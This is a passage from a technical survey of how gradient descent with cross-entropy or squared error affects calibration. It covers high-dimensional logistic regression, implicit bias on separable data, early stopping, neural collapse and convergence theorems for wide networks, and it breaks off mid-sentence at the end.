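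When the classes overlap in the training data, longer training soon stops helping. In the one-weight example, the remaining distance to the training minimum eventually shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 4.2 time units under cross-entropy and every 46 under half the squared error. With 1,000 examples, the minimum is typically 0.065 away from $w^*$ under cross-entropy and 0.09 away under half the squared error, so there is little point in training until the weight is within 0.001 of it.

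### When the number of weights grows with the data

The large-sample formulas assume that $n$ is much larger than $d$. A common rule of thumb is to have five or ten examples per weight. *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) showed that this is far too few.

Sur and Candès simulated 4,000 examples with 800 independent Gaussian inputs, which is five examples per weight. The true logits had a variance of 5, so about 95% of the true probabilities lay between 0.011 and 0.989. The model was well-specified and they minimised cross-entropy exactly, but the fitted weights were still about 1.5 times as large as the true ones on average. For inputs with no effect, the fitted weights had a standard deviation of 4.75, whereas the classical formula predicts 2.66.

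The weights are too large because a model with many weights can also fit chance patterns in the sample. These patterns make the two classes look further apart than they are, so larger weights lower the training cost.

Their theory also predicts the effect on a single prediction. The predicted logit for a new input is 1.499 times the true logit plus random error with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2}\times4.74\approx2.1$. Suppose the true probability of illness is 0.9, a logit of 2.2. The predicted logit is then centred on 3.3, a probability of 0.96, and about two thirds of such patients get a prediction between 0.76 and 0.996. The random error also reduces the correlation between true and predicted logits to about 0.85, so the fitted model disagrees with the Bayes classifier on roughly 18% of inputs.

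More data removes this bias only if the number of weights grows more slowly than the number of examples. With 800 weights, going from 4,000 to 8,000 examples reduces the inflation from 1.50 to 1.17. But if we quadruple both the weights and the examples, the inflation stays almost the same.

| Examples | Weights | Average inflation of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 200 | 1.1703 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 1.1687 |
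| 8,000 | 800 | 1.1681 |

The inflation does not depend on Gaussian inputs. Sur and Candès found the same factor of about 1.5 with inputs that took the values 0, 1 and 2, as genetic data do. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) extends the theory to correlated inputs.

In this theory, the inflation depends only on the ratio $d/n$ and the variance of the true logits. Sur and Candès estimate that variance by drawing ever smaller subsamples until the data become separable, which happens at a larger subsample size if the true logits vary more. We can then calculate the inflation and divide the weights by it. This corrects the average overconfidence, but it doesn't change the direction of the weights, so the random error in that direction remains and every decision stays the same.

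The inflation increases with $d/n$ and becomes infinite at the ratio where the data become separable. This happens at one weight for every two examples if the labels are coin flips, and at a lower $d/n$ if they depend on the inputs.

### Why the weights never settle on separable data

If some weights $u$ classify every training example correctly, adding a positive multiple of $u$ to the current weights moves every logit in the right direction and so lowers the cost of every example. No finite weights therefore minimize the training cost. This holds for both cross-entropy and squared error on a sigmoid output.

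Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that under gradient descent on cross-entropy, the direction of the weights nevertheless converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier. This is the classifier whose smallest margin is as large as possible. An example's margin is its distance from the decision boundary, counted as positive if the example is on the correct side.

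To see why, let $m$ be the logit of an example, with its sign reversed for class 0, so that a positive $m$ means a correct classification. The example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $1/(1+e^m)$, which is about $e^{-m}$ when $m$ is large. This factor is about 150 times as large for $m=10$ as for $m=15$. If the weights double, these values of $m$ become 20 and 30, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Later in training, almost all of the gradient comes from the examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors, so the updates are almost entirely combinations of these vectors. Because the weights keep growing, these updates eventually outweigh the initial weights and all earlier updates.

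A problem with two examples and two weights shows how slow this is. The first example has the input (1, 0) and belongs to class 1. The second has the input (0, −2) and belongs to class 0. There is no constant term. The maximum-margin direction has $w_2/w_1=0.5$, because both examples are then equally far from the boundary. Starting from zero, continuous gradient descent on the total cross-entropy gives

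$$w_1+e^{w_1}=\tau+1, \qquad 2w_2+e^{2w_2}=4\tau+1 .$$

| Time | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Ratio $w_2/w_1$ | Total cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.81 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 4.15 | 0.60 | 0.0013 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 7.60 | 0.55 | 0.0000013 |
| 1 trillion | 27.6 | 14.5 | 0.525 | 0.0000000000013 |

Between the second and third rows, the cost falls a thousandfold, but the ratio moves only from 0.60 to 0.55. Both weights grow with the logarithm of training time, and the error in the ratio shrinks roughly as one over that logarithm.

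The same rates hold in general. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the weights after $t$ steps as a fixed vector times $\log t$, plus a remainder that grows no faster than $\log\log t$. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that the direction also converges at a rate of $1/\log t$ with any constant step size, even one so large that the cost does not fall at every step. If the error were exactly $1/\log t$, reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 would increase the number of steps from 22,000 to about $10^{43}$.

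Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, sped up convergence by increasing the step size to make up for the vanishing slope. For the exponential cost $e^{-m}$, which behaves like cross-entropy when $m$ is large, this improves the rate from $1/\log t$ to $\log(t)/\sqrt t$. After a million steps, the first expression is 0.072 and the second is 0.014. They also found that, with fixed steps, no other cost in a large family improves on the rate of exponential-type costs such as cross-entropy.

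Soudry and colleagues also extend their result to multiclass linear classifiers trained with softmax cross-entropy. The limit is again a maximum-margin classifier, as *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Multiclass Data* (2024) notes in its review of earlier work.

These results suggest a reason to keep training after the network classifies every training example correctly. The direction is still changing, so decisions on new examples may improve even as the cross-entropy on held-out data rises. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) adds that a large margin implies a bound on the error rate for new examples, which could explain why gradient descent generalises well.

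As the weights grow, every predicted probability approaches 0 or 1, whatever the true posterior is. If the classes overlap in the population, these extreme probabilities are wrong, and the training set is separable only because there are few examples or many weights.

### What early stopping achieves

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case. It assumes that the inputs are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$ and finite total variance $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, and that the posterior is exactly $\sigma(w^*\cdot x)$. The true logit has a limited variance, so the labels are noisy. The inputs vary in at least $n$ independent directions, possibly infinitely many, so the training data are always separable. Gradient descent starts at zero and uses a fixed, sufficiently small step size.

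Their stopping rule compares the model with a simplified version of the truth. Let $w^*_k$ keep the $k$ components of $w^*$ that contribute most to the variance of the logit, and set the rest to zero. Training stops at the first step $t$ at which the training cost is no higher than the training cost of $w^*_k$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor, the excess risk is then at most

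$$\sqrt{\frac{\max\{1,\;\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\,\|w^*_k\|^2\}\,\log^2(n/\delta)}{n}}\;+\;s_k ,$$

where $s_k$ is the variance of the logit that comes from the components left out. The first term is the price of learning $k$ components from $n$ examples, and the second is the price of ignoring the others. If $k$ grows slowly enough with $n$, both terms go to zero. Gradient descent with the right stopping time therefore approaches the true probabilities in every problem that meets the assumptions, even if there are more weights than examples. By Pinsker's inequality, the calibration error goes to zero as well.

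How fast the bound falls with more data depends on the problem. Suppose the $i$-th direction of the inputs has variance $i^{-2}$ and contributes $i^{-2}$ to the variance of the logit. The bound then falls roughly as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. If the contributions fall faster, as $i^{-4}$, the bound falls roughly as $n^{-1/2}$.

Wu and colleagues prove a second bound for the case where $w^*$ has a finite length $\|w^*\|$. Training now stops when its cost reaches that of $w^*$ itself. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the inputs in the $i$-th direction, in descending order. Under mild conditions on the scale of the problem, the excess risk is at most of order

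$$\|w^*\|\left(\frac kn+\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{n}}+\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}\,\log\!\big(n\,\|w^*\|\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/\delta\big)}{n}\right)$$

for any choice of $k$. With $d$ independent inputs of equal variance and a $w^*$ of moderate length, this gives $d/n$ up to logarithmic factors, the same rate as the classical $d/(2n)$. The first bound gives only $\sqrt{d/n}$ there. In the example with contributions of $i^{-4}$, the second bound improves the rate from $n^{-1/2}$ to $n^{-2/3}$.

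Both proofs start from a simple property of gradient descent on a convex cost. Let $\hat R$ be the training cost, $\eta$ the step size and $u$ any fixed weights. Each step satisfies

$$\|w_{t+1}-u\|^2\le\|w_t-u\|^2-2\eta\,\big(\hat R(w_{t+1})-\hat R(u)\big).$$

As long as the training cost is above that of $u$, every step therefore brings the weights closer to $u$. The weights start at zero, a distance of $\|u\|$ from $u$, so just before stopping they are within $\|u\|$ of $u$ and at most twice as long as $u$. The stopped model fits the training data at least as well as $u$ does, without having large weights. For weights of limited length, the training cost is a reliable estimate of the population risk, and standard results quantify how reliable.

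### What happens without stopping

Wu and colleagues also prove that training to convergence fails in this setting. The logits keep growing, and because the labels are noisy, some logits will have the wrong sign for their label. The loss on those examples grows without bound, so the expected cross-entropy goes to infinity. The calibration error stays above a positive constant that depends only on the variance of the true logit. For a true logit with a standard deviation of 1, we estimate that outputs of 0 and 1 would have a mean squared difference from the posterior of about 0.12, a typical error of 0.34, even if every decision matched the Bayes classifier's.

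Rescaling the weights would correct the probabilities only if the weights had the right direction, and a further theorem shows that their direction can be badly wrong. The theorem covers problems in which only a few components of $w^*$ matter and the number of input directions is of order $n\log n$. Every classifier that gets all the training labels right then has an excess error rate of at least order $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. To halve this lower bound, we would have to raise $n$ to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 examples to a trillion. With early stopping, the first bound above implies an excess error rate of order $n^{-1/4}$ at most, ignoring logarithms and holding the other quantities fixed, so 16 times as much data would be enough to halve this upper bound. The lower bound applies only when the number of input directions grows along with the data.

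Their simulation had 1,000 examples and 2,000 inputs, with variance $i^{-2}$ for the $i$-th input. The first 100 components of $w^*$ were 1 and the rest were 0. The population cross-entropy and error rate both came close to their lowest possible values partway through training, then rose as gradient descent began to fit all the training labels.

### The stopping time depends on the unknown parameters

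We can't apply either rule without already knowing $w^*$, because each uses the training cost of $w^*$ or of its simplified version. The average cost of $w^*$ is the entropy of the posterior, which is also unknown on real data. Wu and colleagues say that their method is not a practical algorithm. Their bounds hold for gradient descent with an optimally tuned stopping time.

The usual substitute is to stop training when the cost on held-out examples no longer falls. *Fit without fear* (2021) describes this as common practice for neural networks. It is sensible because the held-out cost estimates the population risk, the quantity in the theorems, although the theorems do not cover a stopping time chosen from held-out data. If we used the held-out error rate instead, we might stop much later, because the decisions can keep improving after the probabilities have started to get worse.

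They do extend in part to misspecified models. If $w^*$ stands for the weights with the lowest population risk, the first bound still holds for a broader class of input distributions. However, it then implies only that the cross-entropy approaches the lowest value the model allows, not that the classifier is well calibrated or has a low error rate. In a misspecified model, $w^*$ itself can be poorly calibrated and have a high error rate, as in the earlier example where minimising cross-entropy led to an error rate of 81%.

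Wu and colleagues don't claim that their bounds describe the exact trade-off between stopping training too early and too late. For linear regression, researchers have worked out much of this trade-off using explicit formulas for the path of gradient descent. Those methods don't apply to logistic regression, because the curvature of cross-entropy changes with the weights.

### Early stopping and a penalty on large weights

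A more familiar way to keep weights small is an $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds $\tfrac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ to the training cost. The penalised cost always has a finite minimiser $u_\lambda$, even on separable data. Stopping after $t$ steps has an effect similar to a penalty of strength $\lambda=1/(\eta t)$, so longer training corresponds to a weaker penalty.

We can derive the link from the inequality for gradient descent above. Adding it up over $t$ steps and dividing by $2\eta t$ gives

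$$\tfrac\lambda2\|w_t-u\|^2+\hat R(w_t)\;\le\;\hat R(u)+\tfrac\lambda2\|u\|^2 .$$

The right-hand side is exactly the penalised cost of $u$. If we choose $u=u_\lambda$, it is the lowest penalised cost there is. The penalised cost of $w_t$ must exceed this minimum by at least $\tfrac\lambda2\|w_t-u_\lambda\|^2$, because the penalty curves upward in every direction. Putting the two inequalities together leaves

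$$\|w_t-u_\lambda\|\le\frac{\|w_t\|}{\sqrt2}.$$

The angle between the stopped and the penalised weights is therefore at most 45 degrees, and the stopped weights are between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised ones. This holds at every step and for any smooth convex cost. The relation is loose, but Wu and colleagues show that their guarantees for early stopping also apply to the penalty with little change.

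On separable data, both sets of weights eventually point in the maximum-margin direction. If the support vectors span all the training inputs, the distance between the two sets of weights goes to zero when we match the penalty to the stopping time suitably. If they don't, the distance can grow without limit, though extremely slowly. Wu and colleagues prove that it grows this way for two examples of the same class, such as (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25).

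### Squared error with linear outputs

With linear outputs, finite weights minimize squared error even on separable data. If the targets are 1 and −1, the best possible output is the mean target, $2p-1$.

If there are more weights than examples, many settings of the weights usually fit every target exactly. *Fit without fear* explains which of them gradient descent finds. The slope of the cost is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so if the weights start at zero, they remain such a sum. Only one exact fit has this form, and it has the shortest weight vector. Any other exact fit is this one plus a part at right angles to all the training inputs, which makes the weight vector longer without changing any training output.

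In the earlier problem with two examples, the shortest exact fit is $w=(1,\,0.5)$. This is also the maximum-margin direction, and training with squared error approaches it much faster than training with cross-entropy. The ratio $w_2/w_1$ is 0.50002 at time 10 under squared error, but 0.55 after a million time units under cross-entropy.

The two solutions agree in that problem because both examples are support vectors. They differ if both examples belong to class 1 and have the inputs (1, 0) and (3, 1). The maximum-margin direction is then (1, 0), which depends only on the first example because the second is three times as far from the boundary. Squared error requires an output of exactly 1 for both examples, which gives $w=(1,-2)$. With these weights, a new input of (1, 1) gets an output of −1, while the maximum-margin classifier assigns it to class 1.

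Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, showed that this disagreement disappears when there are enough inputs. For independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance, every training example is a support vector with probability at least $1-2/n$ if

$$d>10\,n\log n+n-1 .$$

The two costs then lead to the same classifier. With 1,000 examples, the condition requires about 70,000 input dimensions. With that many, random input vectors are almost at right angles to each other, as in the problem where the two solutions agree. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in simulations the solutions coincided more often than the theory guarantees.

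Agreement between the costs does not make the classifier good. Muthukumar and colleagues studied the shortest exact fit when a single important feature determines the true output. Let $S$ be the fraction of the true weight that survives in the fitted model, and $N$ the standard deviation of the error from all the other features. For a true output of variance 1,

$$\text{mean squared error}=(1-S)^2+N^2, \qquad \text{error rate}=\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\frac SN .$$

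The error rate here is measured against labels without noise. If $S=0.1$ and $N=0.01$, the mean squared error is 0.81, hardly better than the 1 for a model that always outputs zero. But the error rate is only 3%, because decisions depend on the ratio of $S$ to $N$, not on the size of the output.

This can happen with any amount of data. One of their simulations had 529 examples and 12,167 features, of which 23 were important. For these sizes, their theory puts the boundaries at the following shares of the total variance.

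| Share of variance in the 23 important features | Recovers the true output | Makes the right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.3% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.9% to 4.3% | No | Yes |
| Below 0.9% | No | No |

The entries describe the limit as the numbers of examples and features grow together. In the middle row, more data lead to perfect decisions but never to the optimal parameters. All the examples became support vectors at a share of about 1.2%. Below that share, squared error and cross-entropy produced the same fully trained classifier, whether it was accurate or useless. Random label flips don't change these limits, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

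Muthukumar and colleagues also tested the idea that a large margin explains good generalisation. They increased the number of features in two simulated problems, one with independent features and one where every feature was a noisy copy of the same signal. The margin grew in both, and the error bounds based on it were very similar, but the actual error rate rose in the first problem and fell in the second. They conclude that such bounds are uninformative when a model has far more features than examples.

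With a fixed number of weights and unlimited data, minimising squared error on a linear output recovers $w^*$ only up to a scale factor. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and the labels follow the logistic model, the minimising weights are $2\,\mathbb{E}[v]\,w^*$. The factor is about 0.41 when the true logit has a standard deviation of 1. The resulting classifier makes the same decisions as the Bayes classifier, but its linear output can't equal $2p-1$ everywhere. At a true logit of 3, the output is 1.24, while $2p-1$ is 0.91.

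Early stopping can also help squared error with linear outputs. Wu and colleagues cite earlier proofs for linear regression in which the risk of the early-stopped model approaches the lowest possible value, while the risk of the exact fit may not. In practice, however, *Fit without fear* reports that early stopping improved performance on new data modestly at best for kernel machines, which are linear models with a very large number of features.

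## What has been proved for networks with hidden layers?

Gradient descent on either cost can provably bring the outputs of some networks with hidden layers as close as we like to the posterior probabilities. The proofs apply to extremely wide networks trained with either a suitable stopping time or a penalty on large weights. Other theorems bound only the training cost or the error rate, both of which can be low while the network's probabilities are wrong.

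### Cross-entropy with early stopping

The most general guarantee for cross-entropy comes from Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*. It covers two classes and bounded inputs, and it allows practically any posterior. The network has one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units, and its logit is

$$f(x)=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x).$$

The signs $a_j$ are chosen at random and then stay fixed. Each $w_j$ starts as a random Gaussian vector, and gradient descent changes only these vectors. The constant $\rho$ sets the scale of the logit.

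The proof compares the trained network with an imaginary one that has infinitely many hidden units. In this model, a unit that starts at $v$ moves by some vector $U(v)$. The logit is the average of $U(v)\cdot x$ over random starting points, counting only units with $v\cdot x>0$. Such models can approximate any posterior if we add a constant input. Let $R$ be the larger of 4 and the length of the longest move $U(v)$. More complicated posteriors generally require a larger $R$.

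The next step is to show that a good finite network lies close to the random starting point. If we move each $w_j$ by $a_jU(w_j)/(\rho\sqrt m)$, and no unit switches on or off, the logit changes by

$$\frac1m\sum_{j:\,w_j\cdot x>0}U(w_j)\cdot x .$$

This is an average over $m$ random units, so it is close to the reference logit when $m$ is large. No unit moves further than $R/(\rho\sqrt m)$, so few units switch in a wide network. The initial logit is random and of order $\rho$, so $\rho$ must be small to keep it from distorting the result.

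The units hardly move, so the logit is almost a linear function of the weights and cross-entropy is almost convex in them. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime. The argument for early stopping in logistic regression then applies here too, so gradient descent approaches the good nearby network without moving far from its starting point.

Adding up the errors gives a bound on the excess risk. Ignoring logarithms and constants close to 1, it is

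$$\underbrace{D_{\text{ref}}}_{\text{reference model}}+\underbrace{\tau_m}_{\text{finite width}}+\underbrace{\frac{R^2}{8t}}_{\text{incomplete optimisation}}+\underbrace{(\rho B+R)\sqrt{\frac{d^3}{n}}}_{\text{limited data}},$$

where $D_{\text{ref}}$ is the KL divergence from the posterior to the reference model, $\tau_m$ shrinks as the width grows, $t$ is the number of steps, $d$ the number of inputs, $n$ the number of examples, and $B$ a limit on how far the weights move in total. By Pinsker's inequality, the calibration error is at most half the excess risk.

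The stopping time depends on the target accuracy and on $R$. Reducing the optimisation term to 0.01 takes 200 steps if $R=4$ and 20,000 if $R=40$. The step size is large, at $4/\rho^2$.

The width needed for an excess risk of $\varepsilon$ depends on whether we know in advance how far the weights should move. It is about $1/\varepsilon^8$ hidden units if we know this distance and choose the best weights within it, and about $1/\varepsilon^{40/3}$ if we don't know it. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, these are 100 million and 20 trillion units, ignoring constant factors. A much smaller width, about $R^8$, is enough if the labels are almost certain and a simple reference model predicts them well.

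Ji and colleagues state that about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough in all of these cases. This seems too few when the labels are noisy and the right distance is unknown, because the limit on $\rho B$ then grows as $\sqrt t$, or about $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, so keeping the data term below $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples.

They also prove that the outputs converge to the posterior as the number of examples grows, if the width and the number of steps grow at suitable rates. One permitted schedule uses $\sqrt n/8$ steps and $n^{20/3}$ hidden units, which for 10,000 examples is about 12 steps and $5\times10^{26}$ units. The theorem gives no general speed of convergence, because $R$ can grow arbitrarily fast as we require a closer fit to a complicated posterior.

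### Squared error with a penalty

For squared error, the corresponding work is *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, by Hu and colleagues. (Hui and colleagues, who ran the large comparisons of accuracy, are a different group.) The network again has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and gradient descent changes only the weights into that layer, with an $\ell_2$ penalty instead of early stopping. The required width is an unspecified power of the number of examples, and it increases if some training inputs are very similar.

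The targets are 1 and −1, so the best output is $2p-1$ and the estimated probability is $(f+1)/2$. The posterior must belong to the class of functions that such a network learns easily in the kernel regime, so with $d$ inputs it must have roughly $d/2$ derivatives. Hu and colleagues also assume without proof that the complexity of the trained function stays below a fixed limit.

When labels are random, the excess error rate depends on how many inputs have a posterior near one half. Suppose the share of inputs with $|2p-1|<s$ is at most proportional to $s^\kappa$ for small $s$. The excess error rate then falls at least as fast as

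$$n^{-\frac{d(\kappa+1)}{(2d-1)(\kappa+2)}} .$$

With $d=10$ and $\kappa=1$ this is $n^{-0.35}$, so halving the bound takes about seven times as much data. The best possible rate under these assumptions is $n^{-0.42}$.

Their calibration theorem bounds the gap between output and posterior at every input, which is stronger than bounding the average gap. With $n$ training examples and $d$ input variables, the largest gap is of order $n^{-1/(4d-2)}$. For ten input variables this is $n^{-1/38}$, so halving the gap takes $2^{38}$, or about 270 billion, times as much data. The theorem shows that the outputs converge to the posterior everywhere, but the rate is too slow to guarantee useful accuracy at realistic sample sizes.

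Convergence can be much faster when every label is certain and there is a gap between the two classes in the input space. If the network is wide enough, the probability that it makes no errors on new inputs after training then approaches one exponentially fast as $n$ grows, even without a penalty. The decision boundary also keeps a minimum distance from both classes.

Hu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy has no such calibration guarantee. If all logits stay between −3 and 3, for example, the outputs stay between 0.047 and 0.953, so they can't match a posterior of 0.99. This objection requires the limit to stay fixed as the data grow. With $n$ training examples, a limit of $\log n$ would allow outputs within $1/(n+1)$ of 0 and 1. Ji and colleagues had just proved that networks trained with cross-entropy can approach the posterior on average, though not at every input.

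Hu and colleagues first tried artificial data with random labels, using two hidden layers of 500 units and a penalty under both costs. Squared error came closer to the true probabilities. (The formula they print for the posterior takes negative values, so it presumably describes a rescaled version.) They then trained standard image classifiers, replacing one-hot targets with $K$ points spaced equally far apart on a sphere. The table also gives accuracy after two kinds of attack that change the pixels very slightly to cause mistakes, of which AutoAttack is the stronger.

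| Network and cost | Accuracy | Binned calibration error | Accuracy under PGD attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 95.2% | 2.8% | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, squared error | 95.0% | 1.0% | 30.5% | 4.1% |
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 79.8% | 9.4% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, squared error | 78.9% | 6.8% | 13.8% | 3.7% |

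These calibration figures are fairer to squared error than those of Hui and colleagues, who applied softmax to the outputs. The conversion to probabilities used here matches the targets, although it can give values outside 0 to 1. The calibration advantage is therefore believable for these two networks. Most of the apparent robustness disappears under the stronger attack.

### Global convergence of very wide networks

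In the proofs above, the hidden units barely move, so the network learns few new features. A different line of work lets them move freely. It divides the sum over hidden units by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$,

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\,\phi(\theta_i\cdot x),$$

and trains both the output weights $w_i$ and the inner weights $\theta_i$. The activation $\phi$ can be a sigmoid, for example. As $m$ goes to infinity, a probability distribution over $(w,\theta)$ replaces the list of units. The output is linear in this distribution, so both costs are convex in it. Convexity alone does not prove convergence, though, because gradient descent can only move existing units gradually and might get stuck.

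Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models beyond…*, prove that it cannot settle at a bad solution, under certain conditions. Their results cover squared error with linear outputs as well as cross-entropy. For two classes, the central quantity is the same under both costs:

$$g(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[(q(x)-p(x))\,\phi(\theta\cdot x)\big].$$

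The function $g(\theta)$ measures how strongly the remaining error is correlated with the response of a hidden unit with parameters $\theta$. If the outputs differ from the posterior, $g(\theta)$ is non-zero for some $\theta$, and a hidden unit with those parameters could reduce the error.

Gradient descent changes that unit's output weight at the speed $-g(\theta)$, and therefore

$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\,\frac{w^2}{2}=-w\,g(\theta).$$

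Suppose that training converges to a solution that isn't a global minimum. Then there is a region of parameter space where $-w\,g(\theta)$ is at least some $\eta>0$, and units in the region stay there. If they make up a share $s$ of all units, the average of $w^2$ grows at least as fast as $2\eta s\tau$, so it would grow without bound, which contradicts convergence. The initial distribution must cover the whole parameter space so that some units always start in the region.

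The hard part is showing that units stay in the region while $\theta$ is also changing. Earlier proofs did this for ReLU units, and for bounded activations with a single output. Petit and colleagues repair the argument for bounded activations and extend the method to GELU and SiLU, two smooth activations similar to ReLU, and to a single attention layer of a transformer. Their proofs still require technical conditions on $g$ that are difficult to check at every solution that isn't a minimum.

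The theorem assumes that the weights converge and identifies their limit, but it doesn't bound the time this takes, so it gives no guarantee for a finite training run. The earlier example of the maximum-margin direction showed that a limit can be $10^{43}$ steps away. Under cross-entropy, the convergence assumption can also fail. If the label is certain for a positive share of inputs, no finite logits give the correct probabilities for those inputs, so there is no global minimum for such a network to converge to. Petit and colleagues also show that if the infinitely wide network converges, a wide enough finite one eventually gets within any chosen distance of the lowest risk, but they give no formula for the width.

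The result also concerns the population risk, which is the expected cost over the entire data distribution. With a finite training set, a global minimum of the training cost is only the best fit to the training labels, including the random ones.

Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, give a bound on the expected training cost of networks with several hidden layers, at finite width and finite time. They use squared error, smooth activations, a penalty on large weights, and continuous gradient descent with added random noise. The expected training cost falls exponentially towards a floor, which is lower for wider networks and less noise. With $n$ training examples, each layer must have at least on the order of $n^2$ units, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about 100 million units for 10,000 examples. In their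 experiments, the network moved away from the nearly linear behaviour that other proofs rely on.

However, their theorem bounds only the training cost. It requires the training inputs to be sufficiently different from one another, but the labels only have to be bounded. It would hold even if every label were chosen at random, so we can't use it to determine whether the network has learned the posterior.

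### Training after every example is classified correctly

Under either cost, long training can drive a network's outputs on the training inputs towards the labels, as in the linear models above. For cross-entropy, Ji and colleagues cite a proof that in some networks the logits grow in magnitude without limit on every training input, so the sigmoid outputs tend to 0 or 1.

The last hidden layer also changes, in a pattern called neural collapse. All training examples of a class end up with the same features, and the class averages, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart. With three classes they point 120 degrees apart, and with 100 classes about 90.6 degrees. Hu and colleagues credit Papyan, Han and Donoho with finding neural collapse under cross-entropy in 2020 and under squared error in 2021.

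If the weights of a softmax layer line up with these averages, the correct class has some logit $\alpha$ and every other class has $-\alpha/(K-1)$. The probability of the correct class is then

$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-\alpha K/(K-1)}} ,$$

which is the same for every training example and approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows. With three classes and $\alpha=5$, it is already 0.999.

This is harmless if the labels are certain, because the posterior is then also 0 or 1. If the labels are random, it conflicts with estimating the posterior. Suppose many patients have the posterior (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and nearly the same measurements, which differ just enough for the network to tell the patients apart. After collapse, the network outputs (1, 0, 0) for 60% of them, (0, 1, 0) for 30% and (0, 0, 1) for 10%. The average squared distance from the posterior is therefore 0.54, the same as the label variance calculated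 earlier. Adding patients doesn't reduce this distance, because the network fits their labels too. Temperature scaling can't fix the problem either. Two patients with the same label now have identical features, so no later adjustment of the last layer can separate them, even if the posterior for that label is 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other.

The effect on new inputs is less clear. Ji and colleagues prove that fitting every label also makes the decisions worse in one simple case, with a single input and a classifier that never changes class between neighbouring examples with the same label. Suppose class 1 has a probability of 0.9 everywhere. On average, both examples belong to class 0 in one of every hundred pairs of neighbours, and the classifier picks class 0 everywhere between them, where it is wrong 90% of the time instead of 10%. Its error rate is therefore at least 10.8% on average,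 compared with 10% for the Bayes classifier, however much data we collect. Copying the label of the nearest example is worse, with an error rate of 18%.

They stress that this does not prove early stopping necessary for neural networks, which have many inputs. Recent experiments suggest that it often isn't, at least for decisions. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, some of which had random labels. In shallow models, the test error rose late in training. In larger and deeper convolutional networks, stopping early was almost no better than training until the network had fitted all the random labels. For linear models, the evidence favours early stopping. Wu and colleagues' work on noisy labels supports it, as does *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini,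 2026), which shows that fitting every label can require exponentially more data than stopping early.

After such training, a network can have a good error rate but still give poor probabilities. If a network outputs (1, 0, 0) for every new patient in the example, the squared distance between its output and the posterior is 0.26. The overconfidence of older image classifiers is consistent with this.

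### How fast do trained networks approach the posterior?

For squared error, the fastest general rate comes from Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression…*. The theorem concerns regression, where the aim is to estimate the mean of the target at each input. For a 0-or-1 label that mean is the posterior, so the theorem bounds the calibration error directly. If the posterior has smoothness $s$ (roughly, $s$ derivatives) and there are $d$ inputs, the expected error is at most of order

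$$n^{-\frac{2s}{2s+d}+\epsilon}$$

for any $\epsilon>0$. No method can do much better for all posteriors of this smoothness. With $s=1$ and one input, the rate is almost $n^{-2/3}$. With ten inputs it is almost $n^{-1/6}$, so halving the error takes about 64 times as much data.

The network consists of many small sigmoid networks side by side, and its output is a weighted sum of theirs. Gradient descent trains all the weights, but the number of small networks must be extremely large. For $s=d=1$, it has to grow faster than $n^{186}$, which is $10^{372}$ for $n=100$ examples.

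This number is so large because the proof relies on chance. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data by over-parametrized deep neural…* (2026), which treats data that are not independent, contains a clear version of the calculation. Suppose a randomly initialised small network has a chance of at least $n^{-a-1/2}$ of starting out close to a useful one. The chance that none of $n^{a+1}$ networks does so is then at most

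$$\big(1-n^{-a-1/2}\big)^{n^{a+1}}\le e^{-\sqrt n}.$$

With 100 examples, this is less than 0.00005. Gradient descent then only has to give the useful networks suitable output weights. Kohler remarks that the same rate holds if the inner weights keep their random starting values. So although the theorem is a guarantee about a trained network, it does not show what training the hidden layers contributes.

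For cross-entropy, Kohler and Krzyżak (2023), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized Transformer classifier learned by…*, study a weighted average of many transformers. After each step, the training procedure moves the weights back if they have strayed too far from their starting values. They assume that the posterior is built up from simpler functions, each with smoothness $s$ and at most $k$ variables. Ignoring logarithms, the excess error rate is then at most of order

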